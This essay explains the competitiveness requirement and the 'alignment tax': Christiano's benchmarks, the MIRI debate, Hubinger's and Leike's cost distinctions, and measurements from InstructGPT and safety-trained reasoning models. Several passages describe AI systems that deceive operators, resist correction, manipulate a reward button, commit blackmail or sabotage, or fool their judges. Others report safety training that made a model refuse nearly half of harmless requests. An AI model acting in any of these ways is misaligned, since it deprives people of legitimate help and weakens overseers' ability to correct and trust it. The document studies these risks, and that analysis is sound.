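# The competitiveness requirement on aligned training procedures

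## Background: aligned training and two approaches to alignment theory

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of its methods add something to the ordinary way of building a system, such as more human checking or extra computation, which takes money and time. Under the competitiveness requirement, an aligned training procedure should take little more money and time than its unaligned counterpart and produce a system of similar capability. Otherwise, a developer who skips an expensive safeguard could overtake one who uses it.

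The requirement owes most to Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit. An older tradition, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started instead from the question of what it would mean for any agent to reason and act well. Both traditions have to deal with the way developers now build AI, so this section describes that first.

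### Gradient descent and misalignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the opening of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Developers start with random weights and choose a "loss", a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong on the training examples. A computer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

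The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If *w* stands for the weights and *L*(*w*) for the loss, one step is

*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this a great many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Reinforcement learning works in a similar way but replaces the example answers with a reward, a score for how well the system's actions turned out, and the weights shift so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule, like the score in a game,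 or from human ratings. A "training procedure" is the whole recipe: the design of the network, the data, the loss or reward, and the rule for updating the weights.

Developers choose every part of that recipe, but they do not directly choose the model it produces. Many different settings of the weights can do equally well on the training examples but behave differently on an input the examples did not cover. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

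Misalignment is one way a system of this kind can fail. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defined an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition covers the system's aims, not its skill, so an assistant that misunderstands a request and handles it badly may still be aligned, and a very capable one is misaligned if it works towards something other than what you want.

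Much misalignment would be mild, but Christiano's main concern is what he calls "egregious" misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. It is unclear how likely this is. CSIS grants that blackmail or sabotage by a model may already be malign when it is a means to some other end, but nobody has yet shown whether models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal. Human checking catches some bad behaviour. It works best when the system is less capable than the person checking it, who can then read a record of what the system did and judge it directly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes much of the difficulty to systems that are smarter than their overseers, who then have no independent way to find out the right answer.

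### The unaligned benchmark

A researcher can't say that an aligned procedure costs "little more" than an unaligned one without knowing which unaligned procedure to compare it with. Christiano keeps a few specific unaligned benchmarks in mind, which are training procedures built without regard to alignment, and compares proposed aligned procedures against them.

His best-known example, which he described in 2018, involves an AI that observes the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. In outline it works like this:

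1. A model learns to predict what the cameras will record, given a sequence of motor commands.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate the futures in them, and a second model learns to predict those ratings.
3. When the system is in use, it searches for plans that lead to highly rated futures, and acts on them.

The fuller version trains three components side by side. The predictor forecasts observations one at a time, each depending on the actions that came before, and training raises the probability it gives to the sequences that actually occurred. The reward model learns from human scores of the action sequences that the system rates most promising. The third component is a pair of networks, a policy that proposes actions and a value function that estimates how well things will go from a given point. Both are trained roughly like AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned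 chess and Go by playing against itself. A search looks several actions ahead, using the predictor to simulate the world and the reward model to score the results. The policy then learns to propose the action that the search rated highest, and the value function learns to predict the search's score. The improved networks make the next round of search better, and the process repeats.

Christiano thinks that, with very powerful networks, a system like this could plausibly outcompete humans decisively. It may also be unsafe, which is why he calls it "possibly-unaligned" AI, but the comparison does not depend on the benchmark system being unsafe. He hopes his research will produce a variant that performs nearly as well and does nothing terrible.

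Because the example is specific, researchers can examine each part, asking what might go wrong with it and how many more resources a fix would require. A promise to keep up with "AI" in general would be too vague to check.

### Messy AI and principled AI

Christiano's research starts from a benchmark and tries to fix it. Many methods for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they behave on unfamiliar inputs and how both change as networks grow. He would prefer a method that works however those facts turn out. In worst-case research, he therefore looks for a training procedure with no plausible failure story. A failure story describes how the procedure ends up producing severe misalignment or costing too much.

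This reflects a view Christiano set out in 2016, that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance at only "more than 10 per cent", but thought the case deserved priority, partly because researchers could start on it at once. That choice looks much better now than it did then, since the leading systems of the past decade have all been large networks trained by gradient descent.

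Researchers working on ideal-agent theory start with a more basic question, how a perfectly rational or optimally designed agent would reason and act, and hope to build on the answer. The abstract of a 2015 talk, *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, argues that to be confident in a practical system, its designers need a solid theoretical understanding of why it behaves well, in addition to seeing that it seems to. The model for such understanding is probability theory, which gives a principled way to represent uncertainty about the physical world whatever machine does the calculation. One test of progress is whether researchers could program an incredibly powerful computer, with an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money, to reliably pursue a simple goal such as making as much diamond as possible. If they could, they would have done a large share of the work.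 The thought experiment deliberately ignores how much computation the program would need.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote an account of the disagreement that is still very useful. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* pointed readers to her follow-up on the motives for the institute's research. Taylor describes a choice between aligning "messy" AI, the sort found by gradient descent or brute-force search, and developing "principled" AI based on theories similar to Bayesian probability theory (the theory of how to revise beliefs given evidence). She notes that MIRI's staff did not all agree, and uses "the MIRI view" for opinions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares broadly shared.

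She finds that the two sides largely agree about the dangers but disagree about the remedy. Both think that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that advanced systems would by default gather resources and deceive their operators, and that patching one bad behaviour tends to leave the underlying fault in place.

On the MIRI view, the way to resolve confusion about intelligence is to find the algorithm underneath it. Taylor's example is minimax, a rule for playing games. The player assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person could have discovered this rule by noticing how they think during a game, and they can recognise why a program that follows it picks a move. A trained network doesn't give people this kind of understanding. If researchers train one to guess whether mathematical statements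 are true, it may guess well, but they will have learned little about how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics.

Christiano's approach, as Taylor describes it, starts from the observation that safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers and should not expect to out-invent everyone else. An aligned system that ignores the most effective technology of its day will probably be weak, so researchers should look for a way to turn whatever capabilities exist into equally powerful aligned ones. If an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on some measure of competence, researchers should either build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason or find out what fundamentally prevents it. Good reasoning may also be as untidy as biology, in which case waiting for a clean theory could take a very long time.

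Taylor found all of these intuitions at least somewhat compelling. The later success of deep learning supports Christiano's view of where capable systems come from, but it does much less to settle whether anyone can align them without the kind of understanding MIRI sought.

### Where the requirement came from

The competitiveness requirement grew out of an earlier idea of "scalable" methods, which keep working, and preferably work better, as AI becomes more capable. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano aimed to use such methods to shrink the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values.

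Two of his examples show how a method can fail this test. In the first, a user trains a system by pressing a button that gives it reward. This works until the system becomes better than the user at the task, or good enough at manipulation to get the reward some other way. In the second, a car learns to drive by copying a human driver. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the brake lights ahead, so a faithful copy has the same unnecessary delay, however good the learning system is. The button method becomes dangerous as AI improves, while the copied driver only becomes uncompetitive with systems that learn to drive in other ways.

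Christiano and MIRI shared a concern with scalability, and in the essay he praises the institute for taking it seriously. Taylor et al. (2016) similarly held that their own research programme could not, in the long term, rely on a solution that works only if the system never discovers some discoverable fact or never thinks of some strategy. The demand to match a particular rival design was more specific to Christiano.

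Christiano drew this requirement as a diagram in January 2017. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists him as a speaker on 5 January at a workshop for grant recipients, just before the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI. His slides, in Christiano (2017), *Scalable AI control*, show a "benchmark AI" with its ingredients and, next to it, an "aligned analog" with question marks in place of the method. The analog had to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain so as the ingredients improved. He noted that every possible AI poses a different problem of this kind. If researchers can solve it, "everyone is happy", he wrote, adding an asterisk. If they can't, there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and a legal and political problem replaces the technical one. The difficulty of that problem depends on how close researchers came to a technical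 solution.

The slides used reinforcement learning as their worked example. A short piece of code imports reinforcement learning ready-made from a module named "capabilities", then begins to define a "hopefully aligned agent" on top of it. The agent still needed a good reward. Christiano proposed that a human expert first train a weak agent. The expert and agent would then work together, thinking for longer, to find better decisions than the agent could find alone. Repeating the process should give stronger agents, so long as the expert and agent, given the extra time, always outperform the agent alone and remain aligned. He listed this among the "many problems to solve".

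A month later, in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano gave the demands the names that lasted, which were secure, competitive and scalable. "Competitive" replaced "nearly as efficient" and now covered restrictions on how developers may build a system, as well as overhead and lost performance. He remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that what matters is how much one has to give up to do so.

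"Secure" means that a method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's surroundings. Christiano asks that no input ever cause a system to actively try to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the hardware and the training, though he does not expect good performance on every input. He wants this standard partly because real adversaries exist, and he worries about a future in which launching an attack takes only money, which further attacks can earn. He also thinks that requiring an argument that holds up in the worst case helps keep researchers honest, because without one it is easy to look at an uncertain future and decide that a method will probably be all right.

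"Scalable" keeps its earlier meaning, and Christiano thinks it probably excludes any method in which engineers write the reward function by hand. He adds that a method that breaks down as learning improves needs continual new research to keep up, and developers may then have to choose between alignment and capability.

These are strong demands, and Christiano invited people to push back on the strong versions instead of quietly accepting weaker ones. One response was that they may be neither achievable nor necessary. Researchers could spend years without finding either a provably robust method or a reason why none can exist, and meanwhile the systems that people actually train might turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Christiano thinks either finding would be worth having, because knowing exactly why the demands are impossible would show which of them to relax and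 how much developers would need to coordinate. But this assumes that the search produces one or the other. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25 to 50 per cent, and thought that a failed search would likely turn up some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Such cases would be informative but would not prove that nothing can work.

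## How the extra cost is defined and measured

Christiano has given more than one description of the extra cost he would accept. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, his ideal is an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. He asks that it not need too much more data or computation than its rivals, that developers not have to do extra engineering for each new kind of task, and that the method work with whatever techniques they would otherwise choose. He doesn't specify how much more data or computation would be acceptable.

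Taylor calls an AI system competitive if it is nearly as efficient as the other AI systems, aligned or unaligned, that people could build. This standard is harder to check than a comparison with one of Christiano's benchmarks, because nobody has a list of the systems that people could build.

Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task. An aligned system with 90 per cent efficiency costs about 11 per cent more than the best alternative, and one with 10 per cent efficiency costs ten times as much. The author thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10 per cent gap between safe and unsafe systems, but pretty unlikely that it could handle a tenfold gap. If that is right, raising efficiency from 10 to 90 per cent is worth more than raising it from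 1 to 10, and there is no great need to reach 100.

Researchers usually call the extra cost an "alignment tax" or a "safety tax". The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary defines the tax as a cost to the AI's capabilities, while the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines it as any additional cost of making AI aligned. The two amounts can differ, because a method may take little money or effort to apply and still greatly reduce capabilities.

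### A formula for the requirement

A short formula can restate what these definitions have in common. Let *T* be a benchmark training procedure from some class, and let *A*(*T*) be its aligned version. Write *C* for what a procedure costs and *P* for how well the resulting system performs. The requirement is that for every *T* in the class,

*C*(*A*(*T*)) ≤ (1 + δ) × *C*(*T*)  and  *P*(*A*(*T*)) ≥ *P*(*T*) − ε

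where δ is the largest extra share of cost, and ε the largest loss of performance, that one is willing to accept. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 2 points. A benchmark that costs $100 million and scores 80 then needs an aligned version that costs at most $110 million and scores at least 78. Researchers have to establish separately that *A*(*T*) really is aligned. Otherwise they could leave *T* exactly as it was and satisfy both conditions at no cost.

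The words "for every" make the requirement much harder to meet. Taylor noticed this "universal quantifier" in Christiano's programme and thought that if the programme is doomed, it is probably because finding one good AI system may be far easier than turning arbitrary unaligned systems into competitive aligned ones. Christiano suspected that the task is possible for some lines of AI research and hopeless for others. If he could show that a line was hopeless, he expected to be able to persuade people to treat it with care.

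The choice of class also raises a problem. Wei Dai, a researcher who was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI, argued that even if two research programmes each have an aligned counterpart, someone could combine their products into a stronger unaligned system that has no competitive aligned version. Dai concluded that a meaningful requirement has to treat the whole world as a single research programme. Christiano proposed solving alignment for the first programme, then the second, then the combination, and setting priorities by guessing which combinations developers would use. He expected that a researcher who could handle both parts could often handle the whole, though some combinations would bring new problems. This plan extends the class step by step but gives no guarantee about combinations that nobody has studied yet.

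### Overheads that shrink

Christiano also has a stricter standard. He would count a strategy as a success if its extra cost is sublinear, meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. This share includes both alignment research and the overhead of running the system. In the formula, δ then shrinks as *C*(*T*) grows instead of staying fixed.

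In his exchange with Dai, he first set a stronger requirement, asking for a way to align a system with a constant amount of extra work, however large the original project. When Dai asked him to be more precise, he replied that constant was too strong and that sublinear would do. The table compares these two kinds of overhead with a fixed overhead of 5 per cent.

| Cost of the benchmark | Constant overhead of 10 units | Overhead equal to the square root of cost | Overhead of 5 per cent |
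|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10 (0.001%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 50,000 (5%) |

At 100 units, the fixed 5 per cent overhead is the smallest of the three. The square-root overhead equals it at 400 units, where both are 20, and is smaller for larger projects. It keeps growing in absolute terms, but more slowly than the project.

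A sublinear overhead can still be prohibitively large at the scale that matters. For example, if the overhead is 1,000 times the square root of the benchmark's cost, a benchmark costing 10,000 units has an overhead of 100,000, ten times its own cost. The overhead does not fall to 1 per cent of the benchmark's cost until that cost reaches ten billion units. Developers choosing a method this year need to know the current size of the overhead as well as its trend.

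Theory may not supply that number. Christiano gives the example of a proof that an aligned version of a problem is harder only by a "bounded" amount. The bound might be 1.01 times the original cost (δ = 0.01) or 101 times (δ = 100), and it "really matters" which. He expects researchers will have to measure the overhead and how it scales, and would be thrilled if an alignment method came to depend on a few clearly defined quantities they could track this way.

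He guessed that the overhead is sublinear, though he called both answers plausible. When people told him that there would be strong trade-offs between safety and performance, he replied that alignment might take 1,000 per cent more work, or 10, or 0.1, and that he saw no reason why it should obviously be nearer 100 per cent than 1. He knew of some obstacles that might lead to a proof that the overhead must grow in proportion to cost. One was a translation system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest, which he said "could well be an insurmountable obstruction".

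### The cost of training and the quality of the result

The formula has separate limits for cost and performance. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) introduced a name for each side because he found "competitiveness" too murky as a single idea. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

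If training competitiveness is defined by a lead, the acceptable δ depends on who is building the system. Suppose the ordinary procedure takes 12 months and a careful team is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The team still finishes first if the aligned procedure adds less than 25 per cent to the calendar time. A team with a one-month lead can add only about 8 per cent.

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, applied both tests to each of his 11 proposals and gave his verdicts in words. He also asked two questions about alignment, namely whether people would want a system that really pursued its training objective and whether training would produce such a system.

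One proposal uses reinforcement learning. Developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction, then inspect it with transparency tools, which help show what a network is doing internally. Hubinger thought the training could be quite expensive. The agent has to generate its own experience by acting, it learns relatively little from each attempt, and the features that make the environment reward good behaviour may also make it harder to simulate. Learning to predict text is much easier. But if powerful AI needs reinforcement learning, rivals will face the same expense, and the comparison with text prediction becomes irrelevant. On performance, he questioned whether anyone could design an environment that teaches everything people want from the system, from good decision-making to fine motor control, and thought doing so would be far from trivial.

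The other proposal is imitative amplification. A person answers questions with a model's help, and the model learns to imitate their joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people who consult one another. The person periodically checks the current model for deception and other dangerous behaviour, with help from an earlier version of the model.

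Hubinger expected this training to be competitive for "highly-cognitive" work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, so its competitiveness depends on which kind of work turns out to matter economically. The training could also be uncompetitive if the models are so opaque that they rarely pass the check. Performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the finished system will perform worse than it needs to, even if it was cheap to train.

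It helps to separate the two questions because they have different remedies. More efficient learning might fix a method that is too expensive to train, but it would not help a method whose performance limit is too low.

### Taxes on performance, development and time

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the cost in a way that is closer to a company's accounts. Jan Leike worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that learned from human ratings to follow instructions. He separates lost performance, the effort and money that go into alignment, and the time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.)

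Developers had usually measured lost performance as a drop in benchmark scores. Leike proposes converting that drop into computation. If the aligned model needs *T* per cent more computation in use to regain the original score, the tax is *T* per cent. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100 per cent. This puts ε and running cost on the same scale, which makes it much easier to discuss both in terms of money. The method assumes that more computation can recover the lost performance.

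The tax still depends on which answers are counted as extra. Leike's second example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40 per cent tax. That is right if the model writes all four in addition to its original answer. If the four include the original, the model writes only three extra answers on those tasks, and the tax is 30 per cent.

His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of this went on things like software, research, and hiring and managing the people who rated answers. He thought a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort, which is close to the constant overhead in the table. He added that in practice a bigger model justifies a bigger alignment team, so spending may rise even if the necessary cost doesn't.

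The first pass through the alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model within three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code.

Whether an aligned training procedure counts as competitive can depend on which resource is measured. Collecting human ratings takes little computation but a lot of money and time. Arbital's essay points out that the penalty for involving people grows as AI becomes cheaper relative to their work, and that in the long run an efficient system can need only negligible human labour. A safeguard that takes a person one minute per task might add 5 per cent to the price of a task today, but more than double it once the AI's part costs almost nothing.

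The effect of a percentage tax also depends on the cost it applies to. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research, and supposes that the research for each new generation would cost 1 per cent of that generation's development budget. A 1,000 per cent tax on those systems would raise the total to only 11 per cent of the budget. The same tax on a product that competes for customers would make it eleven times as expensive to run. Leike notes that even for research, such a high tax is workable only if the tax on the next generation isn't much higher, since otherwise the taxes compound.

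### InstructGPT

The best-known early measurements come from InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The researchers started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. Some contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-3. Contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

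Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little additional computation. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a rate of calculation multiplied by time). For the largest version of InstructGPT, fine-tuning on the contractors' answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8 per cent of the GPT-3 figure. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cautions that these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels. Ouyang and colleagues say that spending on data collection and computation, including experimental runs, came to only a fraction of GPT-3's cost, but they give no total. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 per cent suggests that computation was the smaller part of that spending.

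The finished model also lost some ability. After reinforcement learning, scores fell on several public tests of language skills. The researchers tried two repairs, which both appear in the quantity that the training maximised:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))] + γ E[log π(*z*)]

Here E means an average, *x* is a prompt, *y* the model's answer, and *r* the reward model's score. π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, so the term with β penalises answers that were unlikely under the earlier model. The last term rewards the model for still predicting *z*, text from the pretraining data.

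Raising β was simpler, but it reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Mixing in pretraining text worked better. It reduced the drops in score on all the datasets and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. When the researchers varied γ, they found a value that reversed the drops on both reading tests with very little loss of reward. They concluded that they had removed most of the damage and called the method a "low-tax" technique.

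On customers' own prompts, by contrast, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time (give or take 3 points), and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. Alignment training produced a large gain on this measure, which counts different things as performance than the public tests do. The public tests mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while brainstorming and other open-ended writing made up about 57 per cent. Most customers therefore probably would not have noticed the tax, although a translator would have.

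### Reasoning models

Newer language models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to do this through large-scale reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained language model. Its training therefore combines the two kinds whose costs Hubinger had compared. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train such models to refuse harmful requests.

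"Safety Tax: Safety Alignment Makes Your Large Reasoning Models Less Reasonable" starts with s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion weights. It trains the model separately on two datasets, making five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers each time. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning, while DirectRefusal, built for the paper, pairs a short, fixed piece of reasoning with an immediate refusal. The paper then tests the models on competition mathematics (AIME24), a broader mathematics set (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To measure safety, it uses another model to judge their answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

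| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.80% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |

SafeChain about halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points. Training took less than 15 minutes on eight GPUs with either method, so both do very well on Hubinger's first test. DirectRefusal does very badly on his second because it loses so much accuracy.

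The table also shows that the measured tax depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. The SafeChain version has a substantial tax relative to s1.1-32B. Compared with the original model, before reasoning training, it scores almost 16 points higher and is less safe. The DirectRefusal version scores lower on these tests than a model with no reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in two other reasoning models built from the same original, though the size of the tax varied. SafeChain lowered the science score of a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model by only 1 point, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning. Harmful answers also fell by a small amount, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. For a model called LIMO, the science score fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

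These results contradict the SafeChain paper, which reported that its data made models safer and also improved reasoning on some benchmarks. The evidence from AIME24 is weak because the test has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 30 per cent with SafeChain amounts to three of them. The larger tests also show losses, but these come from one simple training recipe and don't show the lowest tax that a careful developer could achieve.

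Other researchers have been trying to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training, and a study in which shorter chains of reasoning gave a better trade-off. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DirectRefusal was the shorter set in Huang's experiment and did far more damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that earlier repairs reduced the loss to a slight one. Its definition of the safety tax says that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance.

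"Inevitably" is too strong. Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative. A more recent attempt to remove the tax altogether comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They define it as

tax = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

where *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training and θ for the weights afterwards. With this definition the tax can't be negative, so an improvement counts as zero.

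Their method trains on safety and reasoning together, and compares the two gradients at every step. If the safety gradient *g*ₛ points partly against the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ, the method removes the conflicting part:

*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (min(0, *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

In two dimensions, suppose that *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−3, 4). The −3 would undo progress on reasoning, so the method drops it and keeps (0, 4). Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected safety step does not harm reasoning. The remaining error depends on the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small. The proof covers the reasoning objective in *J*, so it doesn't cover abilities that the training data leave out.

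The researchers applied the method to three smaller relatives of DeepSeek-R1 and averaged five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Size of model | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |

These results are impressive given how much safer the models became. At 7 billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80. Five rival methods that the researchers ran on the same model all had a larger tax, between 2 and 5.6 points. But the claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax goes a bit beyond the figures. The gain at 14 billion weights would have disappeared if the model had solved one fewer AIME24 question. An average can also hide losses on particular skills. At 7 billion weights, the score on one programming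 test fell from 39.76 to 33.73. When the researchers trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

Removing parts of the method one at a time suggests where the savings come from. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points on one mathematics test and 1.2 on the programming test. Without the reasoning data, it lost 2.5 and 3.6 points on the same tests. Mixing in reasoning data therefore mattered at least as much as the gradient correction. Ouyang and colleagues had used much the same remedy when they mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

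The tests of mathematics and knowledge also miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests, which users would notice quickly. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67 per cent of harmless requests that looked a little like harmful ones before safety training, and 47.67 per cent afterwards. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 22.33 per cent by adding training on harmless examples, with a small loss of safety. The safety scores in their main comparison match those of the version without this extra training, so the near-zero tax on reasoning seems to have been measured on a model that refused almost half of these harmless requests. Leike had warned that benchmarks don't capture this kind of loss.

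### What the measurements leave open

All three experiments depend on a person or model being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Contractors ranked InstructGPT's answers, and other models judged whether the reasoning models' answers were harmful. None of the experiments tested for egregious misalignment, and a strategically deceptive system would presumably give its judges answers they approve of.

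Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, because they worked on current models, they did not face the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Leike wrote that at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques, and that developers will want AI systems to help with evaluation once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The infrastructure for doing this well was still in development when he wrote, so his estimate for InstructGPT does not include its cost.

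A measurement gives δ and ε for only one *A*. If that *A* stops producing aligned systems beyond some level of capability, meeting the requirement takes a different *A* with its own δ and ε, and the old values don't limit the new ones. For example, if training on human ratings has a 2 per cent overhead, a method that would work on systems people can't judge could still have an overhead of 1 per cent or 10,000 per cent.

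InstructGPT's costs may not belong on the aligned side of the comparison. Christiano's unaligned benchmark from 2018 already includes people who rate outcomes and a model that learns from their ratings. Commercial developers would want much of this training anyway, since customers strongly preferred the result. Under such a benchmark, the 60 petaflop/s-days are part of *C*(*T*), and the alignment tax is any cost beyond *C*(*T*).

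More measurements at different scales would help answer the narrower question of whether today's overheads are sublinear. Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 training examples for their smallest model and 15,000 for DeepSeek-R1, which has well over 400 times as many weights. The 15-fold increase in examples is encouraging, but they didn't look for the smallest set that would work. They also don't report the cost of this training as a share of the original models' cost.

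The extra cost of a future alignment method depends heavily on whether the expense is one-time or recurring. Leike would treat the search for an alignment method that works at any level of capability as a one-time development cost. Even a very large one-time cost becomes a small share of AI spending if spending keeps growing. A method that needs a second system to check every action adds to the running cost for as long as anyone uses it, and checking's share of that cost falls only if checking becomes cheaper relative to acting.

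## Why adoption is thought to depend on the extra cost

A developer who takes on a recurring cost for alignment may be competing with others who don't. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano gave two reasons for wanting that cost to be close to zero. One is about what developers will do, and the other is about how researchers can avoid fooling themselves.

### Two arguments for a strict standard

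The strategic argument is that no developer can safely adopt a less efficient method alone. If controlling a system makes it less efficient, each developer has to choose between control and efficiency, and by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Regulation could prevent this, but Christiano expected it to be very difficult even within one country. He thought it would be harder internationally, because a country that held back its own AI industry might fall behind a less prudent one. He thought society would accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but a larger loss makes agreement harder to reach, so he wanted researchers to make agreement as easy as possible.

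People who use AI face a similar difficulty. In his interview with Filan, Christiano pointed out that if handing work to AI is by far the most efficient way to get it done, people who dislike the results have no comparable alternative. Opting out then becomes a coordination problem too.

The methodological argument would hold even if developers were willing to accept less competitive systems. Christiano thinks it is easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive a failing method will be. For example, a method that works only if developers never let a system learn by trial and error clearly fails the requirement, since rivals may rely on that kind of learning. Giving it up might reduce performance by 5 per cent or almost entirely, depending on how AI develops, which nobody knows. Researchers who relax the requirement therefore have to guess,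 and Christiano worries, as he does about security, that they will guess too optimistically. He adds that a method which works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

A treaty that bound every developer would remove most of the force of the strategic argument, but it wouldn't make costs easier to predict. The methodological argument justifies a strict standard only as a research habit. It doesn't show that a method with a 30 per cent overhead is useless, since the method would still be valuable in a world willing to accept that overhead.

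### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the strategic worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference.

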